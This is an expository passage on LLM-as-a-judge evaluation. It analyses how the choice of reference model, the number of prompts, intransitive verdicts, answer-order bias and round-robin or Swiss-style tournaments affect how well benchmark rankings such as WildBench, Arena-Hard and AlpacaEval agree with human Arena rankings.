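An answer scores 1 if it is much better than the reference's, 0.5 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −0.5 or −1 if it is slightly or much worse. The leaderboard multiplies the average by 100. GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2, and its final score is the average of the three, 35.7. Users can limit the advantage of long answers by turning a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a chosen number of characters.

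The size of a lead can depend heavily on the reference. WildBench includes a Llama 3 8B model trained with SimPO, which beats the standard Llama 3 70B on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench, the 70B model leads the SimPO model with all three references, by 3.5 points with GPT-4 Turbo, 13.0 with Haiku and 4.5 with Llama 2. Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its weaker prompt for the judge. Their explanation is plausible because the 70B model leads on WildBench even when the reference is GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's reference, although the two leaderboards use different versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

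In Lin and colleagues' own check against Arena on 14 models, averaging did not beat the best single reference. The Spearman correlation was 0.978 for the average, 0.982 for Haiku alone, and 0.965 for each of the other two references.

Xu and colleagues used 21 models and looked at close pairs as well. They published every model's scores, from which one can count how many pairs each result rests on:

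| Reference | Tau with Arena, all pairs | Pairs under 2 points apart: in Arena's order | Tau | Pairs under 5 points apart: in Arena's order | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 0.900 | 8 of 11 | 0.455 | 15 of 19 | 0.579 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.890 | 3 of 6 | 0.000 | 13 of 19 | 0.368 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.852 | 3 of 9 | −0.333 | 11 of 20 | 0.100 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.852 | 2 of 7 | −0.429 | 12 of 22 | 0.091 |

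Xu and colleagues conclude that averaging over the three references makes up for the weaknesses of each one. For example, Arena ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet above a January 2024 version of GPT-4. On WildBench, Claude leads by 40.9 to 37.8 when Haiku is the reference, but GPT-4 is slightly ahead when the reference is GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2. Claude's lead with Haiku outweighs the other two margins, so Claude also leads in the average, by 28.9 to 28.3.

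However, the contrast between 0.455 and the single references' results, from −0.43 to 0.00, is based on very few pairs. All four counts for pairs under two points apart are below the minimum of 15 that Xu and colleagues set in their first check, where they left the same WildBench result blank. Random guessing on 11 pairs would get at least eight right about 11% of the time. The wider band is somewhat better evidence, and there the average does clearly better than GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 alone but gets only two more pairs right than Haiku.

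Averaging over three references also takes three times as many verdicts as using one. Lin and colleagues say their cheaper method, in which the judge grades each answer on its own, costs $5 per model and the three-reference score costs three to four times as much.

### Several references at the price of one

More comparisons reduce noise whichever references they use, so WildBench's gain could be due to the larger number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval by choosing one reference at random for each prompt, which keeps the number of comparisons the same. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. They tried six mixtures of tiers, such as the strongest with the weakest, or all four together.

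None of the ways of dividing the prompts among several references brought a consistent gain. Tau over all pairs ranged from 0.672 to 0.717, below the averages for single references from any of the top three tiers. For pairs under two points apart, it ranged from 0.045 to 0.080. Each reference covers only some of the prompts, so the Bradley-Terry model has less evidence of each one's strength, and that uncertainty may cancel any benefit from variety. WildBench's average most likely gains mainly from having three times the data, although the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and scoring.

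### No clear rule for choosing a reference

Xu and colleagues found no clear strategy for matching a reference to the models under test, and advise developers to reconsider the choice as better models appear. Their own experiments favored different references. In the human votes, references worked best for models close to their own strength. On AlpacaEval, the weakest references changed the order within tiers the least, while second-tier references had the highest overall tau by a tiny margin. On WildBench, the middle reference did best. Gao and colleagues tried each of their 18 models as the reference and found that, with most strong judges, agreement with Arena fell as the reference became stronger.

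A good reference has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be close enough in strength to the models being evaluated that they win on some prompts and lose on others, but different enough that the judge can see which answer is better. On a leaderboard with a wide range of models, no single reference can be close to all of them. A mid-ranked model is a compromise, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* found that such references work best on Arena-Hard. But a model's rank depends on which others are on the leaderboard, and a mid-ranked model drops as new ones are released.

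## Twenty-two reference models tried on Arena-Hard

The evidence that mid-ranked models make the best references comes from *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, in which Shachar Don-Yehiya and three colleagues tried 22 references on Arena-Hard. They had each judge compare every pair of models on every prompt. This gave them a full round robin, and they could also treat any model as the reference by selecting the verdicts that involved it, so the prompts, answers and judge stayed the same when the reference changed.

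### The experiment

Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, of which 500 are difficult requests from real users, such as software engineering problems and logic puzzles, and 250 are creative writing tasks. The 22 models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They form 231 pairs, and each judge compared every pair on every prompt, giving 173,250 verdicts per judge and about 866,000 in total. The five judges were DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All five have downloadable weights, whereas Arena-Hard's official judges are commercial models.

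Each verdict has one of five levels, from a clear loss to a clear win. For the single-reference rankings, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reduced these to wins, ties and losses and ranked the models by win rate. They then used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the same judge's round-robin ranking, which is based on Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all of that judge's verdicts, and with Arena's human ranking from September 2025.

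### The strongest model makes the worst reference

The table shows eleven of the 22 references, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The last column gives informativeness, the share of cases in which two ranked models get different verdicts against the reference on the same prompt.

| Reference | Tau with the round robin | Tau with Arena | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
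| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| o1 | 0.948 | 0.476 | 60.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.913 | 0.495 | 61.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.905 | 0.543 | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.879 | 0.486 | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.870 | 0.381 | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 | 57.1% |

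Five of the 231 model pairs come out in a different order from the round robin when Gemma is the reference, and 21 do when o3 is. The round robin places o3 first and Llama 4 Maverick near the bottom. Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted each reference's agreement with the round robin against its rank and got an inverted U, with the highest agreement among mid-ranked references.

The curve is more reliable at its strong end. o3 came last of the 22 references with all five judges, on both measures. Llama 4 Maverick was also a poor reference with the two Qwen judges, but it reached 0.922 and 0.905 with the two GPT-OSS judges. The judges rank the models differently, so Maverick may not be as close to the bottom of the GPT-OSS judges' rankings. In their earlier test of 18 references, Gao and colleagues reported only the decline at the strong end.

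### Why a very strong reference wastes prompts

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, none of the other models beat o3. When they all lose, the prompt adds zero to every win rate and doesn't help rank the models. A very weak reference also makes the models hard to rank, because almost every model beats it.

If two models have Bradley-Terry strengths of 0 and 0.4, the second is about 69 Elo points ahead. Against a reference with strength 0.2, halfway between them, the first wins 45% of the time and the second wins 55%. Over 750 prompts, this ten-point gap has a sampling error of about 2.6 points if the results are independent, so the gap is almost four times its error.

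Against a reference with strength 3, the same models win 4.7% and 6.9% of the time. The sampling error falls to 1.2 points, but the gap falls further, to 2.2 points, or 1.8 times its error. The weaker model comes out ahead by chance about 4% of the time, up from about once in 20,000 rankings when the reference is at 0.2. Ranking the two models as reliably as the middle reference does with 750 prompts would take roughly 3,500 prompts with the strong one.

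The loss also shows up in the number of informative prompts, those on which the two models get different results. In this example there are about 380 with the middle reference and 83 with the strong one. The better model wins about 60% of them in both cases. So if the Bradley-Terry model holds, a bad reference makes informative prompts rarer but doesn't change how often the better model wins them.

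Informativeness extends this count to the whole leaderboard. For N prompts and M models,

I = (number of informative comparisons) / (N × M(M − 1)/2).

If a verdict could only be a win or a loss, *I* could not rise much above one half. With 20 models, a prompt separates the most pairs when ten models beat the reference and ten lose to it, which separates 100 of the 190 pairs. The reported values reach 61% because they use all five verdict levels, so a narrow loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts.

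The finer scale also means that o3 wastes somewhat fewer prompts than it first appears to. If 500 of the 750 prompts did not separate any models, its informativeness could be at most 33%, but it is 45.5%. On some of those 500 prompts, one model must have lost narrowly or tied while another lost clearly. A ranking by win rate counts narrow and clear losses the same, so the single-reference rankings in this study use less information than the informativeness figures suggest.

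The benefit of the extra levels is also uncertain. Using Arena-Hard's prompts and an early GPT-4 as the reference, Gao and colleagues compared five-level verdicts with a simple choice of the better answer. The five-level format lowered tau with Arena from 0.83 to 0.75 with GPT-4o as the judge, and from 0.82 to 0.78 with GPT-4 Turbo. Their scoring gave a clear win three times the weight of a narrow one, which may account for some of the loss.

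Across the 22 references, differences in informativeness account for 59% of the variation in agreement with the round robin. Most of that comes from the least informative references. Among the 17 with informativeness above 56%, the share is only about 6%, calculated from the published values. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B are almost equally informative, but their agreement with the round robin is 0.957 and 0.844. Informativeness is therefore useful for ruling out bad references but doesn't help much in choosing the best of the rest.

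### How many prompts a comparison needs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a sign test to calculate how many prompts a leaderboard needs. The test excludes prompts on which two models get the same verdict against the reference. On the remaining, informative prompts, it counts how often each model got the better verdict and checks whether an even split could plausibly produce that count. The table gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The last two columns divide the number of informative prompts by the highest and lowest informativeness in the study.

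| Share of informative prompts won by the better model | Informative prompts needed | Total with the most informative reference (61%) | Total with o3 (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% share corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few to detect that lead reliably with any of the 22 references, but they are enough to detect a 60% share, or about 70 Elo points, even with o3 as the reference.

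These totals are somewhat optimistic because the test is one-sided, which means it checks only whether one particular model is better. People running a leaderboard don't know in advance which of two models is better, so they need a two-sided test. That requires about 783 informative prompts for the 55% case, which brings the totals to roughly 1,280 and 1,740.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also simulated the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size of each difference as well, by drawing from their own verdicts on pairs of models with a small gap. At an average informativeness of 54%, it needed 930 prompts and the sign test needed 1,143, both more than Arena-Hard has.

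Comparing the two models directly would take fewer prompts. If the lead is 35 Elo points, the better model wins about 55% of direct comparisons, and every prompt is informative unless the judge declares a tie. Without ties, 617 prompts are enough.

Comparing alignment methods takes many more prompts. If a new training method leads an old one by one percentage point of win rate and half the prompts are informative, the better model wins 51% of the informative prompts, and the sign test needs about 31,000 prompts in total. Models with the same base probably get the same verdict on more than half the prompts. If only a fifth of the prompts are informative, the total falls to about 12,000, which is still 15 times the size of AlpacaEval.

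*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives an independent estimate that also accounts for disagreement between judges. Anand compared 12 models with GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, using four judges and both answer orders. Anand estimates that the smallest gap a single judge can establish with 95% confidence is 10.1 points of win rate on 500 prompts and 9.8 points on 805. Extra prompts help so little because much of the uncertainty comes from judges disagreeing about particular models. Anand's figures imply that the threshold would stay near 9 points even with unlimited prompts, while a second judge would lower it to 7.5 points on 500 prompts.

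Anand also collected 53 win-rate gains from published papers. The median gain was 7.0 points, and 37 of the 53 were below the one-judge threshold. The threshold is imprecise because it rests on 11 models with complete data and a single reference. It is also stricter than the sign test. A researcher who only wants to know whether one particular judge prefers the new model can detect smaller gaps, but the result may not hold with another judge.

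A fixed number of prompts suits some pairs of models but not others. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) compared 1,000 pairs of leading models, first on a fixed 1,200 test examples and then with a procedure that sets the number for each pair. The fixed sample separated 55% of the pairs with 95% confidence, and the adaptive procedure separated 76%. A pairwise leaderboard could similarly use more prompts for its closest pairs.

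### The reference compared with the judge

Developers usually put more effort into choosing the judge than into choosing the reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the two choices have effects of similar size. The table gives the rank correlation (tau) with Arena's human ranking for each judge. o3 is the worst reference in every row.

| Judge | Round robin | Average single reference | Best reference | Worst reference | Best minus worst |
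|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.305 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.581 | 0.324 | 0.257 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.505 | 0.295 | 0.210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.495 | 0.200 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.419 | 0.257 | 0.162 |

In a round robin, switching from the worst judge to the best raises tau by 0.18. With the judge held fixed, switching from the worst reference to the best raises it by 0.16 to 0.30. (The summary in the paper gives 0.18 to 0.31, since some of its best and worst values differ slightly from its results for individual references.)

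This comparison makes the reference's effect look larger, because the best and worst of 22 references will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. Standard deviations are a fairer measure, at about 0.07 across the judges and 0.04 to 0.07 across the references. Much of the reference effect also comes from o3. Without it, the gap between the best and worst reference shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.20. The judge effect depends just as much on one model, the small Qwen3 8B. Without that judge, the round robins differ by only 0.10. The evidence supports the claim that both choices matter, but it does not show which matters more.

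### A yardstick from the same judge

The inverted U describes how closely single-reference rankings agree with a round robin by the same judge, so it cannot reveal the judge's own biases. If DeepSeek-V3 favours long answers, or answers from DeepSeek-R1, the bias raises the same models in both the round robin and the single-reference rankings, and the two can agree almost perfectly while both are wrong. They also share data, since any given reference appears in one in eleven of the round robin's verdicts.

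Answer order could also add a shared bias. There are only enough verdicts for one per pair and prompt, so the judges did not see each pair in both orders. In Anand's experiment, models' win rates were 8.6 points higher when their answers came first, and one model gained as much as 25 points. This bias would mostly average out over 750 prompts if the order was randomized, but not if it was fixed.

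When the references are ranked by agreement with Arena's human votes instead, o3 is still the worst, but the others fall in a very different order. Qwen3 235B is third from last by agreement with DeepSeek-V3's round robin and second by agreement with Arena. Without o3, the published values for the remaining 21 references show almost no correlation between the two measures (about 0.08).

In the human check, the average single reference is also within 0.015 of the round robin for all five judges, though the round robin needs 11 times as many verdicts. The study's evidence against fixed references therefore applies mainly to extreme ones.

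The best single reference agrees with Arena better than the round robin does. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Qwen3 32B reaches a tau of 0.581 and the round robin 0.495. These values fit a human ranking of 21 models rather than 22, which would mean that Qwen3 32B puts 166 of 210 pairs in Arena's order and the round robin 157. Selection could explain the nine-pair lead, because the best of 22 noisy results usually looks better than it is. Qwen3 32B's tau is 1.8 standard deviations above the average for the references, about what one would expect from the best of 22 random draws.

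Luck may not be the whole explanation, though. Four references (Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 235B, Alibaba's QwQ 32B and GPT-4.1 Mini) beat the round robin with all five judges. The five comparisons use the same prompts, answers and human ranking, however, so they are not independent tests. Testing on new prompts would show whether the advantage is real.

These differences are harder to interpret because agreement with Arena is low overall. No ranking in the study exceeds a tau of 0.59, although Gao and colleagues reached 0.84 on earlier Arena-Hard prompts. One likely cause is that the models are closely matched. Liu and colleagues suspected the same cause in their own check against Arena. Arena's voters also write their own prompts, which may require different abilities from Arena-Hard's difficult technical problems.

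### The advice and its limits

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside reference where possible. A paper that introduces a new training method can use its new model as the reference and compare each existing method with it. This shows which methods the new one beats, but not how the existing methods rank against each other. With up to three models, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than comparing each model with an outside reference. With more models, a paper may still need only a few of the pairs, such as a new method against the standard one and a cheaper version against both.

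This advice suits research on alignment methods, where the main question is usually whether one method beats another. Ranking DPO variants by their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo answers that question indirectly and takes more prompts than comparing them directly. Direct comparison is harder when the models are nearly identical, since the judge may declare many ties or choose almost at random.

When a full ranking is necessary, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using similar leaderboards to choose a mid-ranked model as the reference, and reporting its informativeness with the results. A small trial can check the choice first. They estimated the informativeness of all 22 references from ten prompts and between three and 22 ranked models. The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the full results, and the strongest and weakest models were always among the three least informative references.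 Such a trial can exclude a reference like o3, but it cannot identify the best one, because informativeness only weakly predicts agreement among the better references.

Even choosing a reference at random would be better than choosing the strongest model, o3. A random reference agrees with DeepSeek-V3's round robin at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.82 for o3. The best choice changes as stronger models join the leaderboard, so o3 could become a reasonable reference and Gemma 3 27B could become too weak.

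The advice also depends on judgements being roughly transitive once a leaderboard averages them over hundreds of prompts. When they aren't, as with ChatGPT and Llama-2-13B-Chat, neither a mid-ranked reference nor more prompts will correct the models' order.

### Why the reference mattered less on AlpacaEval

When Xu and colleagues changed the reference on AlpacaEval, their tier averages hardly differed. Even across individual references, the range of tau with Arena was only about half the range DeepSeek-V3 produced on Arena-Hard.

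The models on Arena-Hard were probably also closer in ability. Xu and colleagues ranked 46 models, from early open models to much stronger commercial ones, and with a range that wide, most pairs can be ordered correctly using almost any reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 22 fairly recent models, so a larger share of the pairs was close enough for a loss of information to reverse their order. Each reversed pair also changes tau more when there are fewer models.

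But a smaller experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues complicates this explanation. They repeated the test on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with 11 models of very different ability, from the old Falcon 40B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If closeness in ability were the main factor, the choice of reference should have mattered less there than on Arena-Hard. Instead, agreement with DeepSeek-V3's round robin ranged from 0.964 with Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B as the reference to 0.600 with Falcon.

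Eleven models form only 55 pairs, so each reversed pair changes tau by 0.036. Falcon also accounts for much of the range. Without it, the lowest tau is 0.782, for a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo that may be AlpacaEval's own reference. This experiment measured agreement with the same judge, whereas Xu and colleagues measured agreement with human votes, so the results are not directly comparable. They would be if someone ranked the same models against the same references and measured agreement with both the judge and human votes.

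## Intransitive judgements and a round robin on AlpacaEval

The case for a mid-ranked reference assumes that a judge's verdicts roughly fit a single ordering of the models. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took the stored answers of 20 models, from Vicuna 13B to GPT-4o, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair of models on all 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers twice in each order, which took about 612,000 calls in total. They averaged the four resulting probabilities to get its preference on each prompt.

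### Two measures of intransitivity

Both measures look at three models at a time, A, B and C. The simpler one treats a preference above 0.525 as a win, one below 0.475 as a loss, and anything between as a tie. Three comparisons with three possible results each give 27 combinations. Thirteen of these are consistent with some ranking of the models, allowing ties, and 14 are not. The measure is the share of prompts on which the judge's verdicts are among those 14.

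Only two of the fourteen are strict cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. The other twelve involve at least one tie, such as when A beats B and B beats C but the judge rates A and C as equal.

This count ignores how far a preference is from fitting. If A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, a preference of 0.46 for A over C counts the same as a preference of 0. Xu and colleagues therefore added a soft measure based on the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds for any two pairs determine the third:

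log-odds(A over B) = log-odds(A over C) − log-odds(B over C).

Suppose the judge prefers A to C with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.7. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85, so A should beat B with log-odds of 1.35, or a probability of 0.79. The soft measure makes this prediction for each of the three pairs and averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, which is zero when they are equal.

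On single prompts, the soft measure is very sensitive to small differences between probabilities near certainty. If the judge prefers A to C with probability 0.999 and B to C with probability 0.99, both preferences are nearly certain, but the formula predicts that A beats B with probability 0.91.

### How often verdicts fit no ordering

Xu and colleagues chose four sets of three models, with large or small gaps between their AlpacaEval scores, and tested GPT-3.5 Turbo as a second judge. They also repeated the count without the tie band. Exact ties are very rare, so almost all the intransitive cases in that count are strict cycles.

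| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo: all violations | Without the tie band | GPT-3.5 Turbo: all violations | Without the tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (both gaps large) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
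| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, March 2023 GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, violations are most common when all three models are close. The soft measure shows the same pattern, rising from 0.112 for the first set to 0.143 for the last. Even among the close models, strict cycles occur on only 23 of the 805 prompts.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's much higher rate comes almost entirely from ties. The model mostly picks answers by position, so its preferences in the two orders cancel out and average near 0.5. Without the tie band, its rate is no higher than GPT-4 Turbo's. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, then decide the order.

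A low rate of cycles therefore doesn't prove that a judge is good. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a method draws a random order on each run and answers every comparison from it. Its verdicts are perfectly transitive, but the ranking changes completely from run to run. In the paper's tests, three models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by priority. Llama's verdicts contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable.

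### From single prompts to whole models

GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts contained no cycle between models when averaged over all 805 prompts. A cycle did appear when Xu and colleagues called the judge once per prompt with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5 72B.

The milder form remained even when each pair was judged in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. If a single scale described all three models, GPT-4 Turbo should also have had a win rate of 0.68 against Opus, but it had 0.72.

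That gap is not much larger than chance could produce. If each prompt were an independent win or loss, the observed 0.72 would have a sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. The predicted 0.68 is calculated from two measured rates and would have an error of about 2.3 points, so the 4-point gap would be about 1.5 times its combined error of 2.8 points. The true error is probably smaller, because all three comparisons use the same prompts and answers. But the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 2.6 to 5.4 points, and Xu and colleagues picked this example from a table with 1,140 sets of three models.

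Even a real gap would not show that any single judgement was intransitive. Suppose the judge put the three answers in a consistent order on each of 100 prompts:

| Order on the prompt, best first | Prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus | 38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | 30 |
| Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o | 4 |

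GPT-4 Turbo beats GPT-4o on 50 of these prompts, GPT-4o beats Opus on 68, and GPT-4 Turbo beats Opus on 72. These rates match the observed ones exactly, with no inconsistent verdicts. Models are good at different prompts, which a single strength score per model cannot capture. Xu and colleagues attribute the deviations between whole models to intransitive verdicts adding up, but differences between prompts could produce them too. The same explanation could apply to ChatGPT and Llama-2-13B-Chat, whose order depended on the reference, since such reversals can occur even with a perfectly transitive judge.

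### Twenty references, twenty rankings

Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, which produced 20 rankings. Only four models (20%) had the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings. The researchers conclude that rankings against a fixed reference are unreliable.

Much of this instability would probably occur even with a fully transitive judge, because many of the models are almost equally strong. In the round robin, Yi 34B has an Elo score of 1169 and Qwen1.5 72B has 1168. Against an evenly matched reference, a lead of one Elo point means winning about one more prompt out of 805. Three other models have scores of 1109 or 1110. Of the 19 adjacent pairs in the ranking, 11 are within 20 Elo points of each other. A gap that small is less than three percentage points of win rate, and the sampling error of such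 a difference can reach 2.5 points.

Only five models are at least 30 Elo points from every other model, so it is not surprising that only four kept their rank 20 times in a row. Exact rank is also a strict test, since one model that moves up five places pushes five others down one place each.

As on Arena-Hard, an extreme reference makes the noise worse. Yi-Large leads the round robin by 40 Elo points, but that lead corresponds to less than one percentage point of win rate against Vicuna 13B, which is rated far below the other models.

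A simulation could separate these causes by drawing artificial verdicts from the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, ranking the models against each reference and counting how many keep their rank. Xu and colleagues report no such baseline, so we can conclude from the 20% that the choice of reference affects exact ranks, but not that intransitivity is the reason.

### Answer order and other causes

Xu and colleagues attribute intransitive verdicts to position bias and to judges whose criteria shift from pair to pair. Such a judge may prefer A to B for accuracy and B to C for style.

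The evidence for position bias is much stronger. In the set of three close models, there were 217 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo kept its preference in all three pairs when the answers swapped places. Only one of these prompts had a violation, compared with 67 of the other 588. This is not a clean test, though, because the prompts with stable preferences are also those with a clear winner, where violations are rare whatever the cause. The single violation among the 217 is also very little evidence for shifting criteria.

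Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with using one random order, and helped least among the close models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaging slightly increased violations because it turned contradictory verdicts into ties.

Xu and colleagues also tested six judge prompts on the close models. Some called for a short explanation before the verdict, some included a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 Turbo had written for the task, and some let the judge declare a tie.

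| Prompt for the judge | Prompts with no order effect in any pair | All violations | Without the tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Explanation first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Explanation first, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Explanation first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Explanation first, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

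Asking the judge for an explanation made it less sensitive to answer order but more than doubled the transitivity violations. This may be because explaining a verdict pushes the judge's probability close to 0 or 1, so when the two orders disagree, their average is near 0.5 and counts as a tie. A judge that gives only a verdict might give A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, which averages to 0.6 and still counts as a win for A.

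Adding a tie option to a prompt that asked for an explanation roughly doubled the violations counted without the tie band. Counted with the band, violations fell slightly, from 153 to 144, unless the judge also had a checklist. The checklist alone removed four violations and no strict cycles. All these figures come from one judge and one set of three models, so they are weak evidence for a general rule about prompts.

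### What the round robin gained

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the full round robin. They checked the result against a version of Arena's ranking that adjusts for style.

| Ranking | Spearman, raw | Spearman, length-controlled | Kendall's tau, raw | Kendall's tau, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.814 | 0.950 | 0.632 | 0.821 |
| Round robin | 0.854 | 0.964 | 0.684 | 0.863 |

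Twenty models form 190 pairs. With length control, AlpacaEval orders 17 of these pairs differently from Arena, and the round robin orders 13 differently. The round robin thus puts four more pairs in Arena's order, or five more without length control. Correcting for length puts 17 or 18 more pairs in Arena's order, depending on the design, and requires no extra judge calls.

Even those four pairs may not all be due to the round robin. They come from a comparison with AlpacaEval's published leaderboard, where the judge sees each pair of outputs in one random order, whereas the round robin averages four calls. A fairer test would compare the round robin with a ranking based on the new matrix's column for GPT-4 Preview, AlpacaEval's reference, so that both rankings use verdicts of the same quality. Xu and colleagues also fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the judge's probabilities instead of wins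 and losses, which accounts for another two pairs in the raw ranking.

The round robin also did not remove the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena's voters ranked Yi 34B 17th of the 20 models, but it ranked seventh on AlpacaEval's raw win rate and eighth in the round robin. Controlling for length lowered it to 14th in both.

### The Swim tournament

Since a full round robin needs 190 pairings for 20 models, Xu and colleagues designed a cheaper tournament called Swim (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking). It borrows from Swiss-system chess events, where players meet opponents with similar results, and from binary search. It builds the ranking one model at a time:

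1. Pick a random model to start the ranking.
2. Pick a random newcomer from the remaining models. It will play log₂(s) opponents, rounded up, where s is the number of models already ranked. The minimum is one.
3. Compare the newcomer with a randomly chosen ranked model on every prompt, and fit Bradley-Terry scores to all results so far.
4. Compare it with the ranked model whose score is now closest to its own, leaving out earlier opponents, and fit the scores again. Repeat until the newcomer has played all its matches.
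5. Add it to the ranking and return to step 2 until no models are left.

Adding a new model to a ranking of 16 requires comparing it with four of them. If it beats a mid-ranked model by a wide margin, it is next compared with a strong one, and further results narrow down its place. Building a ranking of 20 models this way takes 65 pairings, compared with 190 for the round robin and 19 for a fixed reference.

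On raw scores, Swim agreed with Arena almost as well as the round robin did, and both did better than AlpacaEval for every number of models tested. For each number, Xu and colleagues averaged the results from 2,000 random selections of models. The selections all reuse the same verdicts, so the narrow confidence intervals do not show how well the result would hold on new prompts. Xu and colleagues did not test Swim with length control, which matters more on AlpacaEval than the tournament design does.

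The matching rule pairs a new model with close opponents, which gives the most information per prompt, but GPT-4 Turbo's judgements were least transitive among closely matched models. The new model's rank then depends on a handful of such matches, whereas a round robin averages over all opponents.

### Newer judges

The judges in this experiment are now old, and at least one direct comparison found much less position bias in newer judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs and, to measure chance variation, also resent the same prompts unchanged. For two judges from 2024, swapping changed 21 and 37 more verdicts per 100 than resending did. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was at most 6.

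Harder comparisons still produce many reversals. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers in a test of advertising. Swapping the order of the answers led to inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% for the best judge. These figures include verdicts that would have changed on repeating the comparison unchanged, so they are not directly comparable with the excess of 6 per 100.

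Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, varied the difficulty of the comparisons. Thirteen LLM judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. When the answers came from six models of different strength, swapping the order changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgement on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat's on 14%. In a harder set, where all six answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates rose to 25% and 44%. Comparisons between alignment methods resemble this harder set.

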